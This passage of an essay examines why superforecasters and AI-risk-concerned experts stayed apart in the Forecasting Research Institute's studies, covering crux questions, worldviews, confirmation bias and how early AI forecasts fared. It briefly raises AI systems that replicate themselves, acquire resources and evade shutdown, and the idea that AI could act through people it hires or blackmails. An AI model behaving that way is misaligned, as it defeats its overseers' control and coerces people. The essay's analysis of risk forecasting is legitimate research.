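Scientists who run adversarial collaborations don't often convert each other either. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025) surveyed or interviewed 29 scholars from 13 such projects, mostly in psychology and economics. Tetlock also worked on the FRI study. About 34% of the scholars said that they or their opponents had changed their views to some extent, 24% reported no change, and about 41% gave answers too complicated to classify. One scholar said that people don't change their minds much but "just open them a little wider". Nobody said that the results had favoured the other side, and five complained that their opponents hadn't moved far enough.

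Unlike FRI's participants, these scholars could design an experiment, agree beforehand on what each theory predicted, and look at the data. FRI's participants were arguing about 2100 and could consult only each other and the news. The survey probably overstates how persuasive the method is, because it relies on people's own accounts and nobody from an abandoned project replied. If two-thirds of the people who finished such projects still reported no clear change of mind, the stalemate over AI does not by itself show that anyone was lazy.

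A much shorter event did change people's estimates of AI risk. For *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed the audience of a book talk at Harvard in March 2026. Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke for about 13 minutes. Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then put questions and counterarguments to him for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13. Of roughly 180 people there, 89 completed matching surveys before and after. Their mean estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment if companies went largely unimpeded rose from 50.5% to 56.9%.

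Newcomers changed their estimates most. Among the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, 60% raised their estimates and nobody lowered one. Among the 32 who had heard a great deal, 22% raised theirs. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimates, and two lowered theirs. The groups had started from similar estimates, so their starting points alone don't explain the difference.

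This appears to support part of Alexander's explanation, because the arguments did move people who were new to them. It also suggests that the effect fades with exposure, and FRI's skeptics had spent months in the XPT before their 80 hours began. But the superforecasters' median for AI extinction fell slightly during the XPT, when the arguments should have been newest to them. If many of them were hearing the case for the first time, it did not affect them as it affected the newcomers at Harvard.

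The Harvard audience had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, and answered the second survey right after the talk, whose speaker later co-wrote the study. Some may have felt pressure to agree, and nobody checked whether the changes lasted. The answer scale also makes it difficult to compare the audience with FRI's skeptics. Respondents picked one of seven ranges, and the lowest was "under 5%". Every skeptic in FRI's study began and ended inside that range, so a skeptic who went from 0.1% to 2%, a twentyfold increase, would have shown no change on the Harvard survey.

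## Other explanations for the disagreement

If a median of 80 hours' work barely moved the skeptics, the two camps probably disagreed for some reason other than a lack of time. FRI considered three explanations besides low engagement. The camps might expect different things from AI by 2030, expect different things over the longer run, or disagree about matters much broader than AI. In the interview that Rodriguez and Harris published, Karger said the evidence favoured the last two. He also saw no evidence that 1,000 hours of discussion would have produced agreement, though nobody has tried it.

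### Expectations for 2030

If the camps disagreed about catastrophe only because they expected different things in the next few years, they should agree once those years have passed. FRI couldn't wait until 2030 to find out, so it asked participants how they would react to particular events. Together they came up with about 250 ideas for cruxes. FRI turned the best into 33 questions that participants answered in about ten minutes each, and asked for about an hour's work on four.

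For each question, participants estimated the chance that the answer would be yes, and the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 if it was. FRI then calculated the chance of catastrophe they must expect if the answer was no. Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of someone who puts the risk at 25%, thinks the answer to a crux has a 20% chance of being yes, and would lower the risk to 6.2% if it was. The forecasts for the two answers, weighted by the chance of each answer, must average 25%, so the forecast if the answer is no must be (25 − 0.2 × 6.2)/0.8, or 29.7%.

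This person starts at 25% and expects the answer to move them either down 18.8 points to 6.2%, with a probability of 20%, or up 4.7 points to 29.7%, with a probability of 80%. FRI calls the worth of such an answer its "value of information", which amounts to the expected fall in entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty. Entropy is H(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p), which is zero for someone who is certain and highest at 50%. With base-10 logarithms, H is 0.244 at 25%, 0.101 at 6.2% and 0.264 at 29.7%. The average after the answer is 0.2 × 0.101 + 0.8 × 0.264, or about 0.231, so the question removes about 0.013. Learning for certain whether the catastrophe would happen would remove all 0.244, so the question is worth about 5% as much. That was typical of the best question for each concerned participant, while the typical figure for skeptics was nearly 10%.

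An answer can be informative to two people without bringing them closer together, so FRI also calculated how much each question would narrow the gap between each skeptic and each concerned participant. The best question was whether METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar organisation would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models could replicate themselves, acquire resources and evade shutdown. The median pair on this question was Blake, the skeptic from the forum exchange, and a concerned participant with the alias Yael.

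| | Blake | Yael | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a yes | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Risk of catastrophe now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| Risk after a yes | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| Risk after a no | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

FRI combined their two estimates into a 22% chance of a yes and expected the gap to shrink from 22.7 points to 21.48, or by about 5%. A weighted average of the last two gaps is 21.7. FRI seems to have calculated the percentage on a logarithmic scale and then applied it to the gap in points. The narrowing is tiny by either method, and all of it comes from the case where the answer is no and Yael worries less, since a yes would widen the gap.

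Rosenberg and colleagues conclude that expectations for 2030 don't explain most of the disagreement. That is probably right, but their test made a large effect hard to find. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can't consistently expect more than a 10% chance of later putting it above 1%, so the skeptics' expected changes had to be small whatever the question. The skeptics were still open to evidence. After a yes on the METR question, the median skeptic would have raised the risk tenfold, to 1%, but thought a yes only 1% likely. FRI also tested the questions one at a time, so it doesn't know how people would react to several surprises together.

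None of this rules out low effort, since most of the answers took ten minutes and better cruxes may exist. But it suggests that the 2022 participants would have gained little by arguing longer about the next few years of AI. Most of the questions McCluskey had wanted to argue about concern the longer run.

### Long-run expectations and worldviews

Both camps in the follow-up study expected very capable AI. The median skeptic gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform human thinking in more than 95% of economically relevant fields, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. FRI also asked when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future. The median answer was 2045 among concerned participants but 2450 among skeptics, and three of the 11 skeptics answered "never".

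Skeptics gave several reasons for the long delay. Even a system that handled 95% of mental work might leave important tasks that needed people, as has happened with self-driving cars. Physical skills, which an AI would need to control resources, might take much longer to develop than reasoning. Companies or governments might also decide not to use a powerful system. The median skeptic put the chance of this at 20%, and the median concerned participant put it at 4%. The concerned camp replied that AI wouldn't need robots, because it could act through computers and through people it hired or blackmailed.

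At a participant's suggestion, FRI also asked about a wider set of bad outcomes over the next 1,000 years. They included extinction, the loss of half the population, and a collapse in average well-being to below 4 out of 10. The medians were:

| When AI causes one of these outcomes | Skeptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |
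| Not within 1,000 years | 70% | 60% |

Over the whole period, the skeptics put the risk at 30% and the concerned camp at 40%. The longer period explains only part of this agreement. At the end of the study, the concerned camp's median for existential catastrophe before 2100 was about 167 times the skeptics', but for the wider list of outcomes before 2100 it was less than five times theirs. Much of the original dispute was therefore about whether AI would wipe people out, rather than whether it would do terrible damage. The estimates for the whole period are also guesses, since nobody has a record of forecasting that far ahead.

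Participants disagreed about what a given future would mean for the risk as well as how likely that future was, so different forecasts of the future can't be the whole explanation. The concerned group's median probability of a year with more than 15% world economic growth by 2070 was 43%, while the skeptics' was 2%. But ten of the 22 participants said that such growth would raise their estimate of the risk, eight said it would lower it, and four said it would make no difference. Some saw it as a sign of dangerous power and others as evidence that people had learned to control AI. Even if a longer debate had settled the growth forecast, the risk forecasts might have stayed almost as far apart.

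Rosenberg and colleagues trace part of the disagreement to differences in worldview. Skeptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly and that theories about the future are usually wrong. The concerned camp started from what happened to other large mammals after humans arrived, and was more willing to trust multi-step theoretical arguments. Both camps accepted that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about whether the extraordinary claim was that AI would kill everyone or that humanity would survive alongside something smarter.

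A concerned participant with the alias Teshi noticed that the two camps also multiplied the probabilities of different events. Skeptics listed what had to go wrong for humanity to die out, while the concerned camp listed what had to go right for it to survive. In an invented example, an outcome needs five steps that each have an 80% chance, so all five happen about 33% of the time. Someone who thinks extinction needs the five steps gets a 33% risk of extinction, while someone who thinks survival needs them gets 67%. They can't settle which outcome should be the default by arguing about any single step.

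The evidence for worldviews is suggestive at best. FRI drew it from participants' comments about AI and didn't separately test how they reasoned about other subjects. Karger mentioned that in the XPT, people who gave high estimates for one risk tended to give high estimates for others, which would fit a general belief that the world is fragile. But Rosenberg and colleagues say they don't know why people rely on one style of reasoning or the other, so "worldview" may only be a name for the disagreement that other explanations don't account for.

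Low effort and differing worldviews may both have contributed to the disagreement. FRI organised both debates around forecasting questions, and participants could have spent many hours on AI without properly examining how far to trust a chain of theoretical steps. At least one skeptic had considered this, though. Gus had followed the argument that AI systems would tend to seek power, but had spent enough time on thought experiments at college to distrust them, and doubted that the two sides would ever settle the matter.

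### Searching for confirmation

*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, *International Journal of Forecasting*, 2025) offered a more psychological explanation, which would make the XPT's result less puzzling. With limited time and attention, participants may have looked for evidence that confirmed what they already believed instead of methodically updating on every clue, as ideal reasoners would. They may have done so more freely when they were unlikely to be embarrassed by the outcome.

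On this account, people should be most extreme about the distant future. This fits the strongest believers in AI risk, whose long-range forecasts were particularly extreme while their short-range ones weren't. They also overestimated other people's long-range forecasts of AI risk.

Both findings have more innocent explanations. Someone who believes that AI will become dangerous in the 2040s should give ordinary forecasts for 2024 and alarming ones for 2100. People who spend their time among worried colleagues may overestimate how common worry is without seeking confirmation. McCluskey admitted to something similar when he wrote that he had mostly forgotten intelligent doubters existed.

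The explanation should also apply to skeptics, who faced just as little risk of embarrassment because they would never find out if they were wrong about extinction. If skeptics had behaved as the believers did, but in the opposite direction, their forecasts would have been unusually low only for the distant future, and they would have underestimated other people's concern. Neither pattern is obvious among the superforecasters. Their forecasts were also too low on AI questions that resolved within three years, where accuracy earned money, and they predicted the experts' long-run forecasts about as well as the experts did. This is only a rough check, because superforecasters as a group aren't the same as the most committed skeptics, and it doesn't show that skeptics weighed the evidence evenly.

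Confirmation bias is closer to the low-effort critique than the other explanations are. A person who reads opposing arguments only to find their flaws has engaged too little with them, however many hours they spend. But if participants lacked time, more hours should help, whereas if they were looking for confirmation, they might use the extra hours only to defend the same forecasts better. The follow-up study's results fit the second prediction better, even though FRI required participants to summarise each other's views.

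### Who joined and whom they trusted

A reader of FRI's 2023 announcement pointed out that joining a months-long forecasting tournament was a much odder choice for an expert than for a superforecaster, for whom forecasting was already a hobby. The experts who joined might therefore have been unusually open to unorthodox ideas, such as the idea that AI could end humanity. The high dropout rate among experts is consistent with this, since many seem to have had second thoughts.

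In the follow-up study, FRI noticed that skeptics spent longer on each question, met deadlines more often and answered email more readily, which might mean they were more conscientious. Some early reviewers of the study guessed that the concerned camp was more open to new experience. Nobody gave the participants a personality test, and the skeptics' extra hours had other causes too. Selection can explain why the groups started far apart, but not why they stayed there, unless the same traits made them hard to persuade.

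McCluskey suspected peer pressure. On the AI extinction question, 88 superforecasters gave forecasts, compared with 27 domain experts and 44 other experts, and he guessed that this put mild pressure on the domain experts to give up their position. The medians did move that way, since the experts halved their estimate and the superforecasters didn't raise theirs. But such pressure would have narrowed the gap, so it can't explain why so much of the gap remained. In the follow-up study, the concerned participants were again the ones who lowered their forecasts, even though the camps were equal in size and people talked one to one, so the pattern can occur without one side being outnumbered.

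Loyalty within each camp is a more promising explanation for the stalemate. The most informative question for the skeptics was whether the median superforecaster from the XPT would put AI extinction at 5% or more by 2030. For the concerned camp, it was whether at least three of five named AI safety researchers would halve their estimates of catastrophe. If they did, the median concerned forecast would fall from 25% to 6%, but seven of the nine skeptics who answered wouldn't change theirs. Rosenberg and colleagues think people were mostly treating trusted peers as a source of information, not simply conforming. Still, someone who discounts the other side's judgement will probably discount its arguments too, however carefully it presents them.

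### How the early forecasts turned out

The finding that superforecasters and domain experts were about equally accurate comes from only 38 of the XPT's 172 questions. (The Forecasting Research Institute, or FRI, counts different dates and versions of a question separately, which is presumably why McCluskey's total was only 59.) FRI's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* reports that the best and worst groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. Neither superforecasters nor experts, taken individually, beat a simple rule that assumed nothing would change or one that extended the current trend.

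The table shows how far each group underestimated AI, by the probability it gave to what actually happened.

| AI result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
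| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts were less accurate than the superforecasters on climate technology. They expected direct air capture to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2024, and the superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. Both groups also expected green hydrogen to be much cheaper than it was, and the experts again made the larger error. The experts forecast faster change than the superforecasters in both fields, but this made them more accurate only on AI. This fits the idea that superforecasters generally expect the world to change slowly, and it makes it seem less likely that they were wrong about AI because they had failed to study that subject in particular.

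The scores support part of McCluskey's account. Superforecasters who dismissed recent progress as hype were badly wrong about the next three years, and experts in the field were less wrong. But even the experts gave the observed results only a one-in-four chance on average, so a closer look at AI wouldn't necessarily have corrected the mistake. The superforecasters' median date for an advanced system was also 2060, so they did not think AI was only hype.

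FRI also compared forecasters' accuracy with their views about long-run risks and found that the correlations were all close to zero. If either the worried participants or the skeptics had understood the world better, the more accurate forecasters should have leaned toward that group's view. The test is weak because it scored accuracy across all the resolved subjects, from bioweapons to renewable energy. Accuracy on AI alone might be more relevant, though four benchmarks would provide little evidence for judging anyone's forecast of extinction.

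### Forecasts from 2026

FRI has since started a regular survey of AI experts, superforecasters and the public. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) reported that the median expert gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem, one of a set of famous mathematical problems that each carry a $1 million prize. Even so, the great majority of the panel's forecasts fell far short of AI company leaders' warnings that superintelligence was imminent.

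Superforecasters have moved closer to the experts on how powerful AI will be. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares answers from the summer of 2025 with answers from April and May 2026. Panel members rated AI's likely impact on society by 2040 on a ten-point scale, on which electricity is an 8 and agriculture a 9. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, which roughly halved the gap.

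Both groups gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. Assuming that happens, the median superforecaster expected it in 2047 and the median expert in 2050. In the XPT, the superforecasters' date for advanced AI had been 14 years later than the experts'. The definitions and participants have changed, so the dates aren't directly comparable, but the superforecasters' date is now the earlier one.

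The panel surveys its members without having them debate. Its superforecasters changed their forecasts substantially in nine months, probably because of what AI systems did in that time. This fits with the skeptics in the follow-up study saying that demonstrations would persuade them more than theory. It also counts slightly against the low-effort critique, because events seem to have changed superforecasters' views when months of argument in 2022 did not.

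It is less clear whether the gap over catastrophe has narrowed. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), superforecasters gave a 70% chance that AI would cause a smaller disaster, with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage, by 2050, and experts gave 62%. For an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity by 2100, the median expert gave 2% if progress to 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid. Even the higher figure is below the 12% that Hadshar reports for the XPT's AI experts, which may mean that the XPT attracted unusually worried experts.

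In 2022, superforecasters put the probability of an AI catastrophe at 2.13%. FRI's post doesn't include an updated estimate, which would help test McCluskey's account. If superforecasters now agree with experts about AI's power but still consider catastrophe far less likely than experts do, then their doubts about AI progress were not the main reason for the disagreement.

FRI's 2026 posts don't report answers to any of the follow-up study's cruxes, and some answers would hardly change the forecasts. One crux was whether AI would solve novel mathematical problems by 2030. The skeptics thought this more likely than the concerned camp did, at 20% against 10%. Both camps said that a yes would leave their median forecasts of catastrophe where they were at the end of the study, at 0.12% for the skeptics and 20% for the concerned camp. The more important METR question has a deadline at the end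 of 2030.
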